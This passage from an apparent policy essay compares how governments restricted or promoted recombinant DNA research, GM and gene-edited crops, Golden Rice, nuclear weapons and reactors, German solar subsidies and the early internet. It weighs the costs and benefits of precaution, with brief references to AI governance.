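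That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for care in experiments with other animal DNA. The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would prevent some worthwhile research. They gave no probability of harm. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt.

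It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should replace it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set out four levels:

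| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating or smoking in the laboratory |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure below that outside; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
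| High | Extending the drug resistance of a virulent human pathogen | Air locks; showers on leaving; filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

A few experiments still had to wait, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The levels were largely guesswork, as Berg and colleagues openly acknowledged. They put mammal DNA above frog DNA because mammals seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people, but nobody had measured the danger. Biologists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect an animal. The conference therefore wanted protection strictest at the beginning. It treated the levels as interim, to be raised or lowered with experience, and listed the research needed to set them. Participants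 also agreed to share weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which they expected to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Over the next few years the feared harms did not appear. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the virus far less infectious in this form than on its own. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. The guidelines still exist, and *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia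 entry, traces the current version to the rules of 1975.

The pause itself delayed two types of experiment by seven months. The larger burden probably came afterwards, when researchers had to build special laboratories and wait for weakened bacteria before they could do work that turned out to be safe.

### Europe's rules for crops

Europe approved each crop separately. Under a 1990 law, replaced by a stricter one in 2001, a company had to submit a risk assessment for every modified plant it wanted to sell, and national governments then voted on whether to approve it. They approved none from October 1998 until 2004, after several governments said they would block new crops until the law required labelling and traceability. Since then the EU has authorised many modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but farmers there have grown hardly any.

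Meanwhile, evidence on safety accumulated. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were worse for human health. They also found that weeds had become resistant to the herbicides farmers use with some of these crops, which is a serious farming problem. These findings don't show that future crops will be safe, so they are compatible with checking new ones. But they are harder to reconcile with rules that treat every modified plant as suspect because of how breeders made it.

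Gene editing made the rules look even odder. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals for decades to cause random mutations in plants' DNA, and European law exempts the resulting plants from its rules for genetically modified organisms. Newer tools such as CRISPR can make one chosen change. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the newer methods are subject to the full rules.

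### What a delay can cost: vitamin-A rice

The best-known estimate of losses from strict crop rules concerns India, which also has a demanding approval system. Golden Rice has two added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype of the rice in 1999. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what India lost between 2002 and 2012 because its farmers were not growing it.

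They started from a pessimistic forecast in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy life years annually, roughly 9% of those India loses to vitamin A deficiency. They valued each year at only $500, discounted the future at about 3%, and subtracted small sums for publicity and breeding. On these figures, releasing the rice in 2002 was worth $2.76 billion. Waiting ten years lost about 1.4 million healthy life years (2 million without discounting) and $707 million.

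Wesseler and Zilberman also worked out how large the feared side effects must have looked to a government that chose to wait. They supposed that it gave even odds that the fears were groundless, and expected to find out in about ten years. Keeping the choice open was then worth

0.5 × $2.76bn × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0296) ≈ $1.07bn

The 0.5 is the chance that the rice proves safe and goes ahead. The fraction reduces the benefit to account for the delay, with 0.1 as the yearly chance of learning whether the rice is safe and 0.0296 as the discount rate. Releasing the rice at once was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared harm, so waiting made sense only if that harm exceeded about $1.7 billion. The calculation subtracts the harm in full, although it includes only an even chance that the harm is real. If $1.7 billion is the average of the two possibilities, the harm itself would have to be about $3.4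 billion. Opponents of the rice have not shown harm anywhere near that large.

The starting date is the weak point. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, argue that Golden Rice did not reach farmers because researchers in the Philippines had trouble breeding the trait into varieties that yield well there. Even without regulation, they would have had nothing that farmers wanted to plant. The Philippines also cut childhood vitamin A deficiency sharply in those years with ordinary nutrition programmes. If the rice would not have been ready before 2012 under any rules, then the rules did India no harm in that decade.

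Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answer that 2002 was the date experienced breeders had expected, and that regulation caused some of the breeding trouble. Because regulators approve one insertion of the new genes at a time, breeders had to cross one approved plant into local varieties repeatedly instead of trying many insertions at once. They add that vitamin A deficiency persists in India, whatever the Philippines has achieved. This reply is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the total loss regulation caused. That share may still be large. If the rules caused only a tenth of the delay, India would have lost over 140,000 healthy life years because of them, by the same method.

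Golden Rice would have faced other obstacles even after approval. According to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, Stone said in 2020 that the rice still needed a company to grow the seed and had no clear path to poor children. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

### The reform of 2026

The EU changed its law on edited plants on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to European rules on modified organisms in three decades. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that the law sorts these plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced are exempt from most of the old rules, though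 seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and any member state may forbid farmers to grow them.

Some of the law steers plant breeding. A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot enter the first category, however small the edit. Organic farmers may not use edited plants from either category, even though the law treats those in the first as equivalent to conventional ones. The organic ban is hard to justify on safety grounds and has more to do with what buyers of organic food think they are paying for.

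The old rules apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, so correcting the effect of the 2018 ruling will have taken ten years. The correction is also partial, since edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate regulatory route, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*. Golden Rice would gain nothing from the reform, because its added genes could not have come from ordinary breeding.

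Six governments voted against the law in the Council of the EU in April 2026, and three, including Germany, abstained. Slovakia and a group led by German organic plant breeders have each since sued Parliament and the Council, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, a campaign site critical of the technology. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said there was no evidence for the claim that people have nothing to worry about (TASR's *PM Fico*). ENSSER, a network of dissenting scientists, argues in its *Statement* that gene editing damages DNA and is less precise than its supporters say. Gene editing does cause some unintended damage, but radiation breeding causes a great deal too, and ENSSER's argument would apply at least as strongly to plants bred that way, which are exempt.

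### Why one set of rules loosened

The biologists who proposed the American restrictions also had to work under them, so they had good reason to find out whether the precautions were necessary. The NIH could revise its guidelines without a new act of Congress. The European law could change only if the Commission proposed a text and Parliament and a large majority of governments accepted it. Adoption came three years after the Commission's 2023 proposal, which followed two years of preparatory study.

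Evidence also affected the two sets of rules differently. The 1974 letter had asked the NIH to run experiments on the hazards, and the Asilomar scheme based each level of containment on an estimate of risk that such experiments could change. If a virus carried in bacteria did not infect mice, the level could be lowered. European law had no such link. Even when the EU's food safety agency found a crop safe, governments could still vote against it or abstain, and they often left the Commission to decide alone. Many of their voters' objections were about corporate control of seed or what farming should be like, which feeding trials could not resolve.

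Some groups gained from keeping the European rules, including organic producers, who sell food on the promise that it contains nothing genetically modified. High approval costs also protect large seed companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford a dossier, so even firms that complain about the rules may benefit from them. Wesseler and Zilberman add that campaign groups raise money by opposing modified crops. The losers were plant breeders without much money and future buyers of crops that did not exist, and they were less organised. In the American case, the losers were the scientists, who were well organised and had influence at the NIH.

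The rice model gives another reason why delays last. When a government expects an answer in ten years, a dollar of feared, irreversible harm counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost. When it expects one within a year, that rises to $1.94, because waiting a little longer costs almost nothing. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new doubt just before a decision. Each short delay can look reasonable, but a government that keeps accepting new doubts may never decide.

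Public trust probably mattered as much as any of this. In 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first shipments of modified soya reached Europe the same year. Shoppers had little reason to believe another official assurance. They also had little to gain by taking the risk, since the early crops mainly saved farmers money. Europeans have been much more relaxed about using modified microbes to make insulin, which patients need.

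The two cases also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say which cause mattered most. Crops grow outdoors and spread pollen, which makes them harder to contain than laboratory experiments. Some of Europe's extra caution followed from that difference and would have been sensible under any institution.

### Whether the early pause was worth it

People who favour steering think the Asilomar halt was well worth it. It was short and narrow, so it held back little research, and because everyone complied, it could prevent nearly all of the harm it was aimed at. Even a small chance of a new epidemic would have justified it. The participants also used the time to work out containment and plan safer bacteria, and without either of these the pause would mostly have postponed the danger.

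They also credit the pause with keeping the research legitimate, which is harder to establish. In the summer of 1976, more than a year after the conference, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant work at Harvard and MIT for several months. The council let the work resume after a panel of local citizens studied it and approved it under extra conditions. The scientists' restraint may have helped, but it was evidently not enough to keep the research legitimate in Cambridge.

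Critics reply that scientists frightened the public about a danger that did not exist. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. The absence of harm doesn't prove that the original worry was unreasonable, but critics have a good point that the scientists closest to the technique did not know the most about its hazard. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive or cause infection, and needed help from people who did. When specialists in infection examined the hazard, they were much less worried.

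The critics' other complaint, that precautionary rules are hard to remove, fits Europe far better than the United States. It suggests that an estimate of a rule's cost should include the years the rule may last after the reason for it has weakened. A rule that costs 1 unit a year costs 3 in total if it lasts three years, but its expected cost is 16.5 if it is equally likely to last three years or thirty. With the same harm and effectiveness, the break-even probability is then 5.5 times as high.

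The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the governance model used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. It stresses that such governance depends heavily on shared norms. Those norms were unusually easy to agree on in 1974, when the field was small, many researchers depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

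Another objection is that the discussion at Asilomar was too narrow. The participants considered whether an experiment might make someone ill, but largely left out what people should use the technology for and who would own it. The summary statement has one sentence on the serious problems that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might bring. Ownership was already an issue, because Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, between the letter and the conference. The application named as inventors Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

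The narrow question was probably one reason the American rules could loosen. Experiments could show whether bacteria infected mice but not who ought to own a gene, and a conference that had taken up both questions might have failed to settle either. Opponents of Golden Rice raised the neglected questions in Europe, where they called it a way for industry to bring in other modified crops. The 2026 law deals with ownership cautiously. Companies that want the lighter treatment for a plant must declare the relevant patents, and a group of experts will study how patents affect breeders, but the code of conduct on fair licensing is voluntary.

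## Nuclear and solar power: one restricted, one subsidised

In 1974 biologists restricted research that nobody had shown to be dangerous, whereas the US Congress took up nuclear weapons after two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Almost nobody since then has argued for a free market in such weapons. Civilian reactors are more disputed, because governments promoted and restricted them at the same time, and critics say the restrictions made them expensive. Solar panels became cheap after governments paid people to install them.

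### Nuclear weapons and a forecast that nobody can score

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the US government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. No private person could make or own a nuclear weapon. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, also controlled nuclear information, and courts could impose the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to injure the United States.

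Congress was sure about weapons, but it wrote in the act that the effects of civilian use "cannot now be determined" and that the law would need revising. Before licensing any civilian use, the Commission had to report on its likely social and economic effects, then wait ninety days while Congress considered the matter. Congress revised the law in 1954 to let private companies build and run reactors. The ban on private weapons did not depend on a forecast about reactors. It was also fairly easy to enforce, because a bomb needs material that only large, conspicuous plants could produce. The potential harm was enormous and the ban could prevent much of it, so the break-even probability was very low.

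Other governments could build such plants too. The main international restriction is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to develop nuclear power and to receive help doing so. Any member can leave at three months' notice.

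Five years before the treaty, President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. A month earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a memo naming eight countries that might get the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, with about 12,187 warheads between them, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Vermeer counts ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which has since dismantled its own.

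Kennedy's forecast is hard to judge because it was conditional. He was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and that August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial one. The treaty of 1968 followed. Nobody can observe how many states would have nuclear weapons without these agreements, and today's low number is what one would expect whether the warning worked or was exaggerated.

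There is good evidence that forecasts of nuclear proliferation were exaggerated. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of them and found most far too pessimistic, partly because analysts concentrated on which countries could build a bomb and neglected which ones wanted to. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the experts maintained a biased reading of nuclear history. Forecasts about things American policy hardly affected are easier to check, and they give some idea of how far to discount the rest. In 1957 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to deploy up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviets deployed four. US intelligence also sometimes underestimated Soviet progress. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

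The treaty probably had some effect too. Only North Korea has left it, and no country has made nuclear weapons while under its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. In the best statistical attempt to measure the effect, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compare countries that looked equally likely to join. They put the chance that a country pursues nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those rates stayed constant for twenty years, the chance of pursuing them at some point would be about 75% outside and 20% inside.

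Countries chose whether to join the NPT, though, and those with no interest in a bomb had the least reason to stay out. Governments that want one hide their interest, so no statistical model can fully correct for this. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* concludes that it may be impossible to isolate the treaty's effect with certainty, although the hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build weapons. The agreements probably kept several countries from going nuclear, but 25 nuclear-armed countries was probably never very likely.

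### How many reactors officials expected

The Atomic Energy Commission also had the job of promoting civilian reactors. It forecast their growth repeatedly, and American policy affected the results, but the errors are too large and too varied for that to explain them:

| Forecast made in | Expected US nuclear capacity | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2 gigawatts by 1960 | less than 0.5 |
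| 1962 | 5 by 1970 | 7 |
| 1962 | 40 by 1980 | 52 |
| 1972 | 825 to 1,500 by 2000 | 98 |
| 1979 | 340 by 2000 | 98 |

Time magazine reported the first of these and the Commission's admission that it would fall far short. The last comes from GAO, the auditing office of Congress, which used official expectations from before that year's accident at Three Mile Island. The 1962 forecasts were too low. Utilities then began ordering reactors in large numbers, and by 1967 Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, had noted how consistently the Commission raised its long-range projection. By 1972 the Commission seems to have been assuming that the boom in orders would continue far into the future.

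A large reactor supplies about a gigawatt, so the 1972 forecast meant roughly 800 to 1,500 reactors. The United States had 109 in 1993 and has built very few since. Even the bottom of the forecast range exceeded the capacity of all American power stations combined in 2000, about 810 gigawatts, so no change to the safety rules could have made the forecast come true.

The main reason is that Americans used less electricity than expected. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, an official analysis from 1994, reports that demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9% a year over the next two decades. A utility that planned on the first rate would have expected to need almost five times as much power after twenty years, but at the second rate it needed less than twice as much. Utilities placed their last order for a new reactor in that period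 in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and they never finished any reactor they had ordered after 1973.

### Why reactors became expensive

Cost was the other reason. Gielecki and Hewlett give figures for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost an average of $623 per kilowatt of capacity. Those begun in 1976 and 1977 averaged $2,132, which was 3.4 times as much and 2.7 times their owners' initial estimates.

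Licensing slowed first. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026), a history of nuclear licensing from a group that wants more innovation in energy, reports that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The regulators' caseload grew sixfold, while their staff grew by only half. A court then required a full environmental review for each licence, which delayed pending cases by about two years. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took thirteen.

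Delay is costly because utilities borrow to build. If a company spends evenly throughout construction and pays 10% interest, the interest adds about 35% to the bill over six years and nearly doubles it over thirteen.

Safety rules also changed while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Most American reactors were custom designs, so a solution for one often did not fit the next. Accidents led to more rules. In 1975 a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama damaged the cables that controlled its safety systems, and in 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, although very little radiation escaped. The average number of employees at a large plant rose from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. In 1978 a typical single-reactor plant had about 23 production workers for each person in oversight, and by 1990 it had almost as many people in oversight as in production.

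Weak demand also raised costs. Utilities that no longer needed a plant urgently had reason to slow construction, and so paid interest and overheads for longer. Because orders were cancelled, hardly anyone built the same design repeatedly and got better at it.

Critics of regulation think the rules explain most of the increase. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. The timing gives him some support, because the rules were tightening throughout, while the accident at Three Mile Island cannot have started the rise. Plants begun in 1968 and 1969 cost 70% more than those begun two years earlier, and most of them were running before the accident. But coal plants became more expensive too. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, calculated in 1981 that the real cost of building nuclear plants had risen by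 142% between 1971 and 1978, and that of coal plants by 68%. Part of the coal increase came from pollution controls, which are also regulation but saved many lives.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed breakdown of construction costs, based on individual components. They found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers got far less done per hour than the industry had assumed.

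This weakens Cohen's claim but doesn't refute it, since rules that change halfway through a job are one reason a site needs more engineers and supervisors. Recent projects are stronger evidence against it. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received their licences in 2012, before most of the construction, and still opened about seven years late at more than twice the original estimate. Builders in Finland and France had similar delays and overruns under other regulators. In South Korea, where one state-owned utility built similar reactors one after another, reported costs fell, although outsiders could not audit the figures. Regulation was probably one of the largest causes of the rise in American costs, but much of that rise came from the combination of regulation with one-off designs and poorly managed construction.

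### The deaths on each side

An estimate of the rules' effects has to include the harm from the fuel that people burned instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, nearly all by replacing coal and so avoiding its smoke. They estimated that nuclear power had caused about 4,900 deaths in the same period.

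Estimates of the harm from nuclear power's slow growth are much less reliable. Peter Lang (2017) calculated that if reactors had kept spreading and getting cheaper as fast as they did before the 1970s, up to 9.5 million deaths would have been prevented and nuclear power would cost about a tenth of what it does. That assumes a trend from the industry's first years would have lasted for decades, which is the same mistake the Commission made in 1972. Manufacturers also lost money on some early plants they had sold at fixed prices, so early prices are a poor guide to what reactors cost.

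Germany's decision to close its reactors allows a cleaner estimate because the plants already existed, so there is no need to guess whether they would have been built. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. A regulator who counts only the risk from reactors will miss deaths like these. Stricter rules brought benefits, including fewer emergency shutdowns, but a rule that prevents one death in a reactor accident and causes ten from coal smoke reduces safety overall.

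### Changes to American licensing

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because people distrusted an agency that promoted the industry it regulated. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible only for safety, and nobody blamed it when a utility decided not to build a plant. That may have made it more cautious than the evidence justified, but it could still change. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third, and within two years it had an inspection system that graded problems by how much they mattered for safety. The industry liked it, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry.

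Recent reforms go further. The 2024 ADVANCE Act told the regulator not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily and cut hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors by more than half. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to rewrite its rules within 18 months, set licensing deadlines and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Experts disagree about whether very low doses are harmful, and the assumption lets critics argue that no plant is ever safe enough. In March 2026 the regulator finished a separate licensing route for new reactor designs, seven years after Congress asked for one, and in July it proposed a much broader revision of its rules.

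Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but warn against changing too much at once. Staff and companies need years to learn new procedures, and the public could turn against reactors again if an accident happened while people thought politicians controlled the regulator. Trump's dismissal of a commissioner has already raised concerns in the Senate about political control. It is too early to say whether the reforms will make reactors cheaper, and faster licensing does not ensure that construction finishes on time.

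### Germany's guaranteed price for solar power

Germany, by contrast, wanted more solar power. In 2000 a new renewable energy law let anyone who put up solar panels sell the electricity to the grid for about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, guaranteed for twenty years. That was more than three times what households paid for their power. The guaranteed rate for new installations fell by 5% each year, but existing ones kept their original rate. The government did not choose the panels or decide how many people should buy them.

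The case for paying so much depended on the learning curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed share each time total output doubles. If the first cost is C and the share is r, the cost after n doublings is

C · (1 − r)^n

The cost of solar panels had fallen by around 20% with each doubling of output since the 1970s. At that rate, ten doublings leave about 11% of the original cost (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand, and world solar capacity grew by roughly that factor between 2000 and 2022, from a little over one gigawatt to more than 1,000. The price of panels fell even further than the formula implies.

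Other factors, such as better research, could explain why costs fell as output rose. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) worked out which changes in panels had made them cheaper and attributed about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Germany was the largest buyer for much of the 2000s, but Japan had subsidised rooftop panels earlier, and Chinese manufacturers, with help from their own government, built most of the very large factories. German policy was therefore an important cause, though its exact share of the fall is unknown.

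Official forecasters missed nearly all of this. In the main scenario of its 2010 outlook, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar power by 2024. The world reached that level by early 2015. For years the agency's main scenarios showed annual installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. The agency replies, fairly, that its scenarios are not predictions, since they assume that governments do only what they have already announced. In that respect they are a little like Kennedy's warning. But errors in the same direction for more than a decade suggest that the agency also underestimated how fast costs would fall.

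The German policy worked anyway, because it didn't depend on a forecast of solar power's growth. The law aimed to at least double renewable energy's contribution by 2010, and by then renewables' share of German electricity had nearly tripled. But the guaranteed price did depend on a forecast of what panels would cost, and the government's mistake there was expensive. When panel prices collapsed after 2008, the guaranteed price fell more slowly, and buyers rushed to profit from the gap. Germans installed more than seven gigawatts of solar panels in each year from 2010 to 2012, with payments guaranteed for two decades.

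Consumers paid through a surcharge on their bills, which covered all renewable power and peaked at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. That year, a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours paid about €240 before tax, while many large industrial users paid a much lower rate. In the mid-2010s, solar owners received around €10 billion a year for about 6% of the country's electricity. The surcharge ended in 2022, when the government took over the payments from general funds.

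Manuel Frondel and other German economists objected early on that subsidising solar power was a very expensive way to reduce emissions. Wind power was cheaper, and because the EU already capped emissions from power stations, German solar power mostly freed permits for others to use. The economists were largely right about emissions in those years, but they gave less weight to the cheaper panels that came later, most of which went to buyers in other countries who had never paid the surcharge. The policy may have been very good for the world even though it was a poor deal for German consumers.

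### What each kind of mistake costs

A government that restricts a technology needs some idea of how likely the harm is, how much of it the rule will prevent, and what people will do instead. With reactors, what people would do instead mattered most, and regulators hardly considered it. A government that subsidises a technology can know less about its harms if they are plainly small, but it needs a reason to think that buying more will make it cheaper. If solar's learning rate had been 10% instead of 20%, cutting costs to the same 11% of their original level would have taken 21 doublings of cumulative output, a more than two-million-fold increase that no subsidy could have paid for.

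German legislators did not know that the rate would hold, but they limited the possible losses. The law of 2000 originally offered the guaranteed price to new panels only until the country had about 350 megawatts. If solar power had never become cheaper, the worst outcome would have been roughly the payments for that capacity, around €160 million a year or a little over €3 billion over twenty years. Parliament raised the limit and then removed it as the industry grew, and the very large bills came afterwards.

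Mistakes with subsidies are also easier to see than mistakes with restrictions. The German surcharge appeared on every electricity bill, which put pressure on politicians to cut the guaranteed price for new panels, and by 2012 that price was below 20 cents. The government couldn't cut the price for existing panels because their owners had contracts. When a utility doesn't build a reactor, the loss doesn't appear on anyone's bill, and the people who die from coal smoke don't know that a licensing rule played a part.

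Reactors were restricted, but they also received generous public support. Congress paid for research, limited the industry's liability for accidents in 1957 and offered loan guarantees in 2005. Utilities had applied to build 28 reactors by 2010, but have completed only two of them. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, blames both government policy and the complexity of the technology, and would end the subsidies and the liability limit. Part of the difference between solar and nuclear is that a factory makes millions of identical panels and can improve them every year, while a reactor takes a decade to build and may be the only one of its design. This fits Collingridge's preference for many small units.

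Paying for a technology can also spread its dangers. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries and helped create the inspection system that the treaty relies on. But Vermeer judges that it probably also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

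## The internet in the 1990s: public funding, then few rules

The US government paid for the early internet, as it had for the first reactors, but it did not then license the companies that used it. In 1995 it handed the main network to private operators, and over the next few years it chose to make very few rules for online business. Opponents of early AI regulation often cite the internet as a technology that government handled well. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, judge that this hands-off approach looks better in hindsight than a 1992 law on home taping. Supporters of early regulation draw the opposite lesson, because they think Congress waited to see what social media would do and then never acted.

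### How a research network became a business

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for much of the early work on the internet. Its researchers wanted computers on different networks to exchange data, and in 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published common rules for doing so, later known as TCP/IP. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) built a network to link six supercomputer centres, and this network became the backbone that other research networks joined. Traffic at one stage doubled every seven months, according to *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996). By early 1992 the backbone's lines were about 800 times as fast as the first ones.

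The NSF allowed little commercial traffic on this backbone, so companies built their own networks. In 1991 several of them complained that the contractor running the backbone was using its position to help its own commercial subsidiary. The NSF then planned for several competing backbones, chose companies to run the exchange points where these would connect, and helped regional research networks pay for commercial connections. Every regional network missed the first deadline for switching, some by months, but the NSF shut down its backbone on schedule on 30 April 1995. The handover was also a kind of steering because it affected who could compete to carry traffic, though it left people free to choose what to use the network for.

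Greenstein (2001), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, reports that opening the internet to business went better than even the most optimistic managers at the NSF had forecast. Caution had been reasonable in 1992, because technology built for government users often needs expensive changes before anyone else will buy it, but internet access needed hardly any. A small company could add billing software to the kind of equipment universities already used and make money even in a thinly populated area. Thousands of companies tried different services in different places, and the many failures cost little. Greenstein adds that the NSF was lucky, because the World Wide Web appeared at about the same time and gave ordinary people a reason to go online.

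The economist Mariana Mazzucato uses this history in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) to argue that governments can choose directions for innovation and can create markets as well as repair them. She points out that public agencies took risks that private investors avoided. The IMF (2020) reports that when a critic told her officials can't follow hunches, she replied by asking why the United States had spent billions on GPS long before Uber depended on it.

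Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato’s Entrepreneurial State*, accepts that the government paid for the internet's building blocks but asks whether it ever envisaged anything like the commercial internet. If it didn't, he argues, the internet was a lucky by-product of defence spending and is no evidence that officials can pick winners. Greenstein's later history of the internet supports him. According to Mueller (2016), in *How Privatization and Competition Freed the Web*, Greenstein found that the NSF invested to serve its research mission and had no plan to produce large economic gains.

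Mazzucato's argument about design is better. In a Project Syndicate article, she and Fausto Gernone point out that the early internet only delivered data and left programs to the computers at each end, so anyone could add a new service without asking the network's owner. They doubt that private companies would have built it that way, and cite AT&T, which in 1955 persuaded the federal telephone regulator to ban a device that reduced noise on the line. The example also counts against regulators, since one imposed the ban, which a court overturned the following year.

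Both sides can be right. The agencies that paid for the research only needed to believe that connecting computers would help researchers, and did not have to choose how the technology should reach the market. Keeping the design open also required little foresight, and was valuable mostly because nobody knew what people would build.

### The decision to make few rules

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 because, after two court rulings, online services could reduce their legal risk by not reviewing what they carried. In 1991 a court ruled that CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because the company did not review what it distributed. In 1995 another court treated its rival Prodigy as the publisher of a user's message, partly because Prodigy tried to remove offensive posts.

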